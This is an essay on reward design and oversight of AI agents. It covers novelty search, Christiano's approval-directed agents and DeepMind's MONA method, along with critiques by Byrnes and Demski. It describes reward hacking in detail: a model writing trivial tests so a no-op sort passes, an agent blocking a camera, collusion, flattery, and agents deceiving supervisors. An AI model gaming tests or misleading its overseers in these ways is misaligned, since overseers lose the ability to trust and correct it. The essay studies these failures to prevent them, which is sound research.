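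According to a mathematical model that Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, the halfway reward helps mainly because it makes success less rare, and less because it arrives earlier. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a large reward only if it finishes close to a target. When it starts far from success, its learning time grows roughly exponentially with the square of its initial error. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the agent moves in, but it hardly depends on the number of time steps. The agent first learns to reach the target and then straightens its path.

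This helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could learn from a reward that came only at the end of a long game, since every game it played against itself had a winner. The model is an easier case than the ten-decision example, though, because its steps add together. A later step can make up for an earlier mistake, whereas a single wrong decision in the ten-decision example ruins the design.

But someone has to decide where the halfway point is. A supervisor who could offer half marks for a triangle would already have foreseen much of the truss. The supervisor could instead reward something that takes no foresight, such as the load a structure carries before it fails. But a simple truss with one diagonal missing can fold under almost no load and so score worse than a mediocre beam, while thickening a beam raises the score every time. An agent that followed this reward step by step would probably keep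 improving its beams rather than discover the truss.

### When the score points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further, arguing that pursuing an objective can prevent you from reaching it. One of their examples is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse. They call a problem *deceptive* if following the score leads a reasonable search method away from the solution.

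They tested the idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The program repeatedly copied and varied the highest-scoring networks. This method differs from policy gradients, but it also depends on what has already been tried. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line.

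The other version, *novelty search*, ignored the goal. A robot that finished at point *x* scored

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

the average distance from *x* to the *k* nearest finishing points, μᵢ, of other robots. (For dist, they used the squared distance between two points.) The comparison covered the current population and an archive of robots that had been unusual in their time. A robot that hit a wall scored well if no other had hit that wall, but the tenth robot to do so scored badly. Eventually the easiest way to finish somewhere new was to learn to get around walls.

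The harder of their two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. The search for the goal solved it in 3 of 40 runs, and randomly choosing which networks to copy solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, after trying about 35,000 robots on average. In the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but the search for the goal tried about three times as many robots as novelty search.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. In 15 simulated seconds, controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. Selecting for distance can favour controllers that fall forwards as far as possible, which covers some ground quickly but is a poor start for learning to walk.

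They concluded that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't look like progress, so a search that keeps only apparent progress discards them. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide a search. In Clearer Thinking's *AI creativity and love (with Joel Lehman)* (2023), Lehman accepted that researchers can aim directly at a modest goal, such as improving a benchmark score by 3%, but thought this was much harder for something like a whole new neural network architecture.

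The maze is better evidence against that particular score than against having goals. Straight-line distance was a guess at how to measure progress, and the walls made it a bad one. Distance along the corridors would have been a good guide, but the designers would have needed to know the way through to calculate it.

Novelty search also requires some foresight from its designers, who have to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which suits a maze. When they removed two outer walls, robots could keep finding new places by wandering around outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for the goal solved it in 2. An agent rewarded for unusual structures could likewise fill its archive with odd heaps of bars. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

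Later experiments support the diagnosis but suggest more than one solution. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), the search for the goal failed in all 100 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 48, and a search for behaviour that departed from recent trends succeeded in 67. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) kept the objective but split it up, for example by counting the reward earned in each quarter of the maze separately. The program could then keep a robot that did well in one region even if its total was poor. In the paper's maze tests, this worked better as the number of regions grew, and with 16 or 64 regions it beat a leading method designed to preserve variety.

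### Finding stepping stones without a supervisor

An agent may find stepping stones even if its supervisor can't name them. Dharna and colleagues argue from results like those in games that reward-driven algorithms can create new knowledge, not just fill in gaps between their training examples.

A supervisor can provide stepping stones by setting tasks of varied difficulty. Mishra and colleagues note that an agent trained with GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. Training therefore concentrates on problems at the edge of the agent's ability, and that edge moves as the agent improves. Vastola and Rajan found a related effect in their model, where large variation in conditions between episodes temporarily made the agent explore more, and its learning time grew polynomially instead of exponentially. A supervisor who wants the truss could therefore set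 gaps of many widths, starting with a shelf bracket, without knowing which widths will lead to it.

Language models can also write their own easier tasks. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) prompts a model to write three easier problems leading towards a hard mathematics problem, without solving any of them. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined which of these intermediate problems helped most on 100 hard problems. Most of the best ones shrank the numbers or simplified the conditions, and very few taught the trick the solution needed. This is encouraging because a model can often simplify a problem without knowing how to solve it.

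Another approach is to encourage exploration with a *curiosity reward*, a bonus for reaching situations unfamiliar to the agent. Researchers often test such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key and score the first points. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program did very well at many other games but scored zero on this one. In 2018, Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random settings. It predicted badly on unfamiliar screens, so they used its error as the bonus, and their agent beat the average human score. Curiosity rewards can also distract an agent. In another experiment that year, Burda and colleagues put a television with unpredictable pictures in a simulated maze, and an agent that earned a bonus for prediction errors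 learned to reach its goal much more slowly.

In 2019, Lehman and Stanley introduced Go-Explore, which they built with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and Jeff Clune. It keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game, treating screens as the same place if they look alike when shrunk to a coarse grey image. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point and tries random actions from there. After exploring, it trains a network to follow the best routes reliably. Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the previous best.

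Go-Explore gets much of the benefit of a halfway reward without anyone choosing the halfway point, because it doesn't have to repeat five lucky decisions before trying the sixth. But the original version relied on restoring a saved game. An agent can easily reopen a saved drawing of a bridge, but it can't undo a failed experiment on a real one. A later version learned to return to earlier points in the game without restoring a save.

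Competition can produce stepping stones as well. In 2019, Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned rewards for using objects, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. Each tactic created a new problem for the other team to solve. However, the researchers had supplied the boxes and ramps and made the agents able to move and lock them. The full sequence took hundreds of millions of games.

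Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and interesting things with no fixed end point. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues applied this idea to programs that write software. In their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes changes to the program's own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It archives versions that work, even if they score badly, so that later changes can build on them. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%, and the best version's ancestors included some that had done worse than their parents. Scores improved less when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version.

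The language model stayed the same throughout, so it must already have been capable of proposing every change. That fits the view that a search can build only on what it tries. But the model would have been very unlikely to write the final program in one attempt, and the archive let it reach that program through a series of much more likely changes.

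## The view that a supervisor should reward plans it can recognise as good

On both of the earlier views, the load test determines whether an agent's drawing of a truss earns a reward. A third view is that the supervisor should decide this by studying the drawing, regardless of the test result.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described this kind of agent in 2014 and called it *approval-directed*. In his account, an agent named Arthur, who works for a person named Hugh, estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually rates an action by the results he expects from it, so Arthur often does what an agent pursuing those results would do. The two agents differ when Arthur can see a consequence that Hugh can't. At chess, an agent trying to win plays the strongest move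 it can find, whereas an approval-directed agent plays the move that Hugh would think strongest.

Christiano thought this was often worth accepting because mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably do lazy work, and Hugh will notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, since Hugh would correct it if he knew.

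Hugh still has to choose his ratings with care. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −100 to a crossing that ends in a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.9 to the detour, the expected rating for crossing falls to −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour. Approval reward, like the 1/*m* reward for the truss, therefore requires the supervisor to put a number on how bad a failure would be.

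### What the supervisor's ability limits

Christiano conceded that the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. Hugh could still get plans he couldn't have produced himself, because a supervisor who would never have thought of a truss may see the merit of one in a drawing. The supervisor is limited by what they can recognise as good, and how far that usually exceeds what they can invent is a separate question.

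A supervisor can also waste the agent's inventiveness by rating badly. Christiano noted that if Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, and Hugh gave a high rating only to the action he would have picked, Arthur would just be following instructions. A supervisor who decides in advance that a beam is best, and rates each drawing by how closely it resembles one, will get a beam. They can get the truss only if they look at the proposal before deciding which design is best.

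Christiano proposed addressing this limit by strengthening the supervisor along with the agent. When Hugh rates a proposed action, he can ask Arthur for help. Together they are more capable than Hugh alone, so they can supervise a slightly better Arthur, who can then help with harder ratings. Hugh rates only a random sample of proposals, and a model trained on his answers predicts his ratings of the rest.

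For the truss, the first agent might only be able to calculate how hard a load pushes or pulls on each bar. A supervisor who had thought the truss was flimsy could see from those figures that no bar is close to breaking. Training would then make trusses common and produce an agent that understands them better. That agent might help the supervisor follow a stranger design, such as one that uses tensioned cables to hold its struts apart. The supervisor never has to judge a design far beyond what they understand at that step, although the last design might have meant nothing to them at the start.

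The chain depends on each supervisor recognising a real improvement in the next, and a mistaken belief about cables could pass from one agent's advice into the ratings that train its successor. Christiano later developed the idea into a family of training methods called iterated amplification. Byrnes (2026) points out in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that building an agent that does only what its supervisor would approve of is much harder than it sounds.

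### Judging how the work is done

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes a broader case for judging work by the reasoning behind it. Ought, which builds the AI research assistant Elicit, observes that people often trust a result without having seen similar attempts succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools using minerals in the surrounding sediment, which record the Earth's magnetic polarity when the layer formed. Other archaeologists can check each step of this argument even though nobody can go back and check the date itself.

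Designers supervise a machine in this way by dividing a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. A system that reviews the evidence on iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, discard studies of the wrong kind of patient, and summarise what remains. A person can show the system how to do each step or rate its attempts. Ought argues that this makes AI useful for tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as thirty-year forecasts. Supervising the steps also leaves no final score for the system to exploit.

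Ought acknowledges that supervising only the process can reduce capability. Developers can almost always raise a particular score by training all the steps together for the final result, but the steps may then stop making sense separately. Computer vision and language processing both moved to this kind of training, and the older, more structured systems now perform much worse than the newer ones. A company that supervises only the process may therefore lose to one that doesn't, at least on tasks with a score that people trust.

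The meaning of *process supervision*, the usual name for the method, has also changed. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on Daniel Filan's podcast (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that people now typically use the term for rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise the total reward. An agent trained this way has a reason to take steps that look good and also set up a high reward later, so it can still learn a plan that the supervisor would reject if they understood it.

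### Training each step on its own reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that reason by combining approval with *myopic optimisation*, which trains each action only on the reward given for that action. They called the method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Suppose the agent in the truss example designs the load test in its first step and draws the bridge in its second. It might propose placing the whole load directly above the supports, a test that almost any structure would pass. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, because the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward.

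In situation *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a*ᵢ with the highest value of

*r*(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ) + E[ γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁,*a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂,*a*ᵢ₊₂) + … ].

The first term is the immediate reward, and the expectation E covers the rewards for all the later steps. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

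*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ),

where *r*ᴵ is any immediate reward from the task and *r*ᴬ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the approval looks ahead.

Suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 0.10 for proposing a thorough load test and 0.08 for proposing an easy one, because the easy one looks a little odd. The agent's bridges then earn 0.6 on average after a thorough test and 1 after an easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 adds this later reward to the supervisor's, for totals of 0.70 and 1.08, so the agent learns to propose the easy test. MONA leaves out the later reward and compares only 0.10 with 0.08, so the agent learns to propose the thorough test. The supervisor doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the easy test, as long as they rate it slightly lower.

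Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the situations and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts. Such paths run through every later situation and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but stop at the current step in MONA. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current action by any available means, including misleading the supervisor about what the action will do.

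MONA thus replaces reward hacking through long plans with reward hacking in single steps. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that this is a good exchange, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the supervisor's judgement, does less damage, and can't take the agent far into situations that no person has experienced. MONA does nothing to prevent flattery, the most familiar example of single-step reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns good ratings by agreeing with its users. As Lindner told Filan, ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA, because people usually rate one response at a time.

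The resulting agent can still carry out long plans if the supervisor understands why each step is useful. It also doesn't have to copy what people do. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it might work at a speed and scale that open up new strategies, or think of a new strategy and explain to the supervisor why it would work. An explanation can persuade the supervisor to approve an idea they would otherwise reject, but it also gives the agent another way to mislead them.

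### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The load-test example follows the pattern of a programming experiment that Farquhar and colleagues ran with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a description of a problem and wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. The program earned a reward for passing the tests, less a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also affected training on the tests.

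After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the arrangement. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned higher rewards during training but did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. Both agents had tried the trick during training, so MONA didn't succeed just because its agent never found it.

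Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests, since they were correct and should have scored as well as hard ones. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also thought that the agent initially tended to write reasonable tests and that MONA gave it no incentive to stop. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the pressure to write easy tests, but the preference for good ones has to come from the supervisor or the base model.

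The experiment is also weak evidence that an agent can outdo its supervisor. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They didn't give that instruction to the copy that scored the tests, so the supervisor was stronger than the agent. In the comments under the blog post, one of the researchers accepted this but argued that a weaker model could probably have done the scoring, since it only had to check whether each test was valid and correct.

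The second experiment used a game on a 4-by-4 grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found this strategy, while one trained with MONA learned to push in one box and stop. When the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed that behaviour.

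For the game, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for the behaviour they wanted, then used the value of each position under that policy as the approval, sometimes with random errors added. The supervisor therefore already knew the right strategy. The game shows that approval can keep an agent away from a trick the supervisor dislikes, but not whether approval leads to good strategies the supervisor hasn't thought of.

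In a third experiment, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used nationality in loan decisions, against the designers' wishes, while one trained with MONA did not. In an auction game, two agents could profit by agreeing who would win each round. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they tried several ways of colluding but ended up bidding competitively. They also ended up bidding competitively under MONA, so the game couldn't show whether MONA helps prevent collusion.

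### How far ahead to optimise

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are two ends of a range. A designer can pick a horizon of *M* steps and train each action on the task rewards within that horizon, plus the supervisor's approval of the state the agent has reached by then. This is MONA if *M* is 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning if *M* covers the whole task, since the approval is then no longer used. A fixed horizon leaves out all task rewards beyond it, whereas a discount shrinks distant rewards gradually but never to zero.

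In the grid game, when approval was accurate, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task properly, and longer horizons led it to block the camera. When the approval contained large errors, a one-step agent often failed at the task, but the researchers could still find a horizon long enough for it to succeed and too short for it to block the camera. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the horizon could safely be longer when more boxes were needed. Outside a game, the designer won't know how many steps the easiest trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

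A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path because of a reward it sees there and ends up with −91. For the same reason, a short horizon can't guarantee safety. An agent may carry out the first half of a trick because it looks good for some other reason, and then need only a step or two to finish it.

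The designer must also decide what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the supervisor can judge accurately. In the truss example, it makes more sense to approve a whole drawing than one bar at a time, which would be tedious and might fail because a lone diagonal bar can look pointless until the others are in place. Lindner told Filan that a designer might let a research agent work for an hour before someone judges its approach, whereas ordinary training might let it work for a day and judge the result. He would set the limit at the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

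### Six ways to decide on approval

MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Each makes the reward depend more than the last on what actually happens, and so allows more strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand.

| How the supervisor decides | What new strategies it allows |
|---|---|
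| 1. Asks, "Could I finish this plan myself, and would this step help me?" | Unfamiliar first steps, if the supervisor could take over and complete the plan |
| 2. Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Plans the supervisor can follow but couldn't devise or carry out |
| 3. Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Plans the predictor understands, even if the supervisor doesn't |
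| 4. Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and looks at the result | Steps whose value shows only in the result, if the supervisor can build on them |
| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and looks at the result | Anything that works in the simulator, whether or not anyone understands it |
| 6. Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the reward as usual | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning allows |

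Someone who knows only beams would probably reject a half-drawn truss under the first method, because they wouldn't know how to finish it. Under the second, they could approve it if they saw what the triangles were for and trusted the agent to add the rest. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The difference between recognising a plan and inventing one also matters most under this method, since the supervisor never has to produce or complete the plan.

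The third method can allow the truss even when the supervisor can't follow the drawing, as long as the engineers they consult can. But a predictor may forecast a high score regardless of how the agent will get it. For example, traders in a prediction market would make money by noticing that an agent had set up a trick and betting that it would succeed. The supervisor would see a confident forecast and reward the first step of the trick.

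Filan raised a similar concern about supervisors who make their own predictions. Suppose an agent proposes an odd company structure. A supervisor won't approve it if they see nothing promising in it, or if they see that it would make money by shady means. The danger is a supervisor who correctly expects large profits but doesn't see where they will come from. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely when a person works through the consequences in their head. It seems more likely when a plan delegates work to other people or programs, since a supervisor may know what a hired firm is supposed to achieve without knowing how it will do so.

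With the fourth method, the agent can influence the supervisor's own actions. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task by having a frozen model, which training didn't change, finish the task after the agent's first step. They used the reward the frozen model earned as approval for that step. Reward hacking returned, even though the optimisation was still myopic. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it could learn to steer the frozen model towards decisions that earned a high reward. This is probably the most useful of the experiments for anyone who wants to build such a system, because checking what happens next seems an obvious way to improve approval.

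The fifth method loses most of the benefit of MONA, but it gives the agent no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, such as a real inspector who might take a bribe. The agent can still learn to exploit bugs in the simulator.

A rule against any feedback from the world might be too strict for simple tasks. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers considered an agent that books restaurant tables and said the supervisor should probably see the immediate result of each click. This would prevent many silly errors at little risk. For example, if the supervisor wrongly approved opening the menu page, they could approve going back at the next step.

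### What the method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. They write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, since the foresight behind the move surprised people. MONA gives an agent no incentive to learn strategies that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent.

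Filan, who follows computer Go, thought Move 37 was a poor example. When Lee Sedol returned to the board, he thought hard about the move rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators also seemed to understand it after a while, although they weren't sure it was the best move. Filan suspected that a top player in 2016 might have rated it highly, but that a good amateur would not have. He said some opening moves computers have found since then are harder to accept, but that people can often see their merit after following about ten more moves. Lindner replied that a panel of experts could debate each move before rating it. He expected this to miss some exceptional moves but still produce play well above human level.

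MONA can at least do better than imitation. Suppose an amateur Go player can accurately estimate their chance of winning from any position if they play the rest of the game themselves. Their usual move gives them a 40% chance, and another move, which they wouldn't have thought of, gives them 45%. An agent that imitates the player makes the usual move, while an agent trained with MONA on the player's estimates makes the better one and can improve on the player's habits again at the next turn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and approval of this kind, the agent's expected total reward from every position is at least as high as the supervisor's.

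They describe this as one step of improvement on the expert, and imitation as zero steps. AlphaGo Zero took many such steps, because after each improvement it learned new estimates from its own stronger play. A supervisor's estimates continue to reflect the supervisor's own play unless something improves them. Further steps could come from strengthening the supervisor, as Christiano suggested, or from measuring how the agent's own games turn out, but the second method would bring back outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects how that policy would continue. This result is of little use in practice for understanding unanticipated strategies, because such a supervisor would already know the value of every move under perfect play.

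Filan suggested measuring directly how much capability is lost by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far it surpasses its supervisor. Go would be a good test because the researchers could afterwards compare the program with others that had learned from wins and losses. The published experiments can't show how much capability is lost, since their designers built each task so that the measured reward was misleading. MONA's agent wrote better programs than the agent it was compared with partly because the other agent had learned to cheat. On a task where the reward was a sound measure of success, MONA's agent could easily do worse.

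Approval can also make learning easier. Lindner reported that in some experiments MONA agents found good first steps sooner and then explored from there. A reward at the halfway point has the same benefit and a similar limit. The supervisor has to recognise the halfway point when the agent gets there, though they don't have to name it in advance. Lindner also thought that collecting the approval would probably cost more than myopic training saves on computation.

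For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, in which people could usually find and fix reward hacking. They recommended it for tasks where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, and for future systems that hack their rewards in ways people can't detect. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

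### Learning what to approve

The approval in the grid game came from a policy that the researchers had calculated, and nobody will have such a policy for a real task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with approval learned from examples. Heath first checked the original result using the data DeepMind had released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. This check confirmed what the released data contain, but it did not rerun the experiment.

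Heath then trained two simple models on recorded moves. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second. With the best version of this approval, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed.

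The training runs lasted just 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the trick back. Heath's second model also needed training examples of the trick, so the supervisor had to know about it beforehand. A more realistic test would train the approval only on what the supervisor likes and see whether the agent finds a trick that nobody had labelled.

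## The view that supervisors cannot reward what they cannot understand

Using approval reward means giving up very good plans that no supervisor can understand. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably worthwhile for systems far more capable than people. Sceptics think it may sacrifice nearly all the value of such a system, because the strategies people can't follow may be the ones they most want from it. These sceptics don't recommend rewarding results instead, though, because a good result that nobody can explain may not be what the supervisor wanted.

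### Bringing the judge inside the agent

The agent theorist Abram Demski describes the problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He starts with *wireheading*, in which an agent gets its reward by interfering with whatever produces it. Suppose an agent wants the highest number from the program that calculates the 1/*m* reward for a truss. If it can edit that program, its best plan is to make the program return a million for every design. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. Designers can solve it by having the agent rate each plan with the program as it is now. The unedited program gives 0 to a plan that edits the program but produces no structure, so the agent has no reason to make the edit.

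The hard problem arises when a person gives the ratings, because an agent seeking high ratings can get them by deceiving or brainwashing that person. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, explains that Christiano's approval-directed agents use the same trick, rating each plan by what the supervisor thinks of it now. A supervisor who has not yet been brainwashed gives a low rating to any plan for brainwashing them.

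Demski saw two problems with this solution. Someone has to make sure the agent's learned model of the supervisor is trustworthy, and the agent has to compete with agents that plan ahead. The agent can't ask the real supervisor to rate each plan. Byrnes points out that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, and expects useful AI work to require billions or trillions of ratings.

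Byrnes recasts the second problem as a limit on what the supervisor knows. A supervisor outside the agent can see that a device works without understanding it, but a model of the supervisor inside the agent's planning has to rate ideas before there is anything to watch. Byrnes imagines an agent that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A real supervisor would have no idea what it meant, so a faithful model of them couldn't rate the idea either. The truss is a much easier case, because someone who has only built with beams still knows what bars and joints are and can at least tell what the agent is proposing.

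Perhaps the agent could learn the goal from examples and then plan freely. Demski considers an agent that learns from labelled recordings what counts as building a bridge. It might meet the learned standard by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Designers could instead have it learn how the physical world works and apply the labels to physical situations. But "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" would then fit the examples at least as well as "bridge-building", and more labelled examples couldn't distinguish between the two. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. For people to answer, the agent would have to explain its model of the world in terms they understand, which is the difficulty the designers were trying to avoid.

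### What an auditor would have to know

Byrnes made a more detailed case in 2023, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He was responding to a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had explained to him. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's designers, later confirmed that it was the same idea as MONA. Under this proposal, the agent thinks in a sealed environment, perhaps for hours, and then proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email. Auditors rate a small fraction of these proposals before anyone acts on them. Each rating changes only the thinking that led to that proposal.

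Byrnes agrees that this would keep training from gradually reinforcing harmful ways of gaining power. His main complaint is that the agent might never get anything significant done. In his analogy, whenever you write an email, you sincerely believe that the world will end just before you press Send, and that your boss will then meet you at the Pearly Gates and judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The world doesn't end, but you believe the same thing about your next email. You would care about what an email achieved only to the extent that your boss could predict it. Byrnes warns against picturing a bored employee instead, because a bored employee still knows that there will be a meeting next week.

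Suppose such an agent is designing an aeroplane. It proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses for tempering, a heat treatment that makes hardened steel less brittle. The question could be excellent, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy and about the design so far. The agent built up that knowledge by working on the project, and the auditor might have to redo much of that work to catch up.

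Byrnes adds that because the agent isn't trying to advance the project, the audit itself must pick out the one useful proposal from 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look similar. Suppose an auditor passes every useful proposal and mistakenly passes 1 in 1,000 useless ones. If half of the proposals are useful, 99.9% of those that pass will be useful. If only one in a million is useful, about 1,000 useless ones will pass along with it, so only about 0.1% of those that pass will be useful.

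A language model trained on engineering texts would probably do much better than one in a million before any audit, because it would already tend to ask sensible questions about bolts. Training with a penalty for moving away from the base model would preserve this advantage over proposals that auditors rate equally, but not over worse proposals that they consistently rate higher. Suppose the base model is 100 times as likely to ask a useful question as to suggest an impressive but pointless test, and auditors rate the test 0.3 higher. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the test relative to the question by e⁶, or about 400, which makes the test about four times as likely as the question. Byrnes's one in a million is therefore probably too pessimistic a starting point for a language model, but training on auditors' ratings can still make the model favor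 pointless proposals over useful ones.

In Byrnes's next example, an agent is working on cheaper lidar, which measures distances with laser light, for cars. It proposes buying the American laser safety standard for $225, saying it isn't certain how to calculate the legal limit for one kind of pulse. The auditor can't see whether this is true. The agent may already know the answer and propose the purchase because auditors like to see caution. The auditor could ask whether they would be uncertain themselves, but either may have worked out something the other hasn't. Training would therefore reward purchases that look informative to an auditor, whether or not they help the agent.

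Wasting $225 hardly matters, but the same mistake with a wind-tunnel test could be expensive. The argument also applies only to information from outside the current step. Byrnes notes that an agent that knows what confuses it can think harder about that and write a better proposal, so training does reward self-knowledge within a step. He would also let the agent consult a stored copy of the internet. If that copy included the laser standard, the agent would have good reason to look up what it didn't know. It still couldn't use a stored copy to find out what the bolt factory did last week.

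Finally, Byrnes argues that this kind of training rules out good actions, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, that are taken for reasons people can't follow. Suppose the aeroplane agent has learned from thousands of failure reports to distrust bolts tempered at a certain temperature, but can't explain why. An auditor who sees no reason for the email will rate it poorly, even if asking would prevent a crash. The laser purchase wouldn't have this problem, since anyone can see why a designer might want a safety standard. Byrnes expects long audits with AI assistance to reduce the loss of such good actions but not eliminate it.

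### Larger steps and better-informed auditors

The bolt email is hard to judge partly because it is a small piece of the project. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah suggested steps of perhaps 100 actions, such as clicks, with a supervisor who could see what the agent had already done. With steps that long, an aeroplane agent could submit a whole study of the bolts, including its unanswered question about tempering, which a metallurgist could judge far more easily than a single email.

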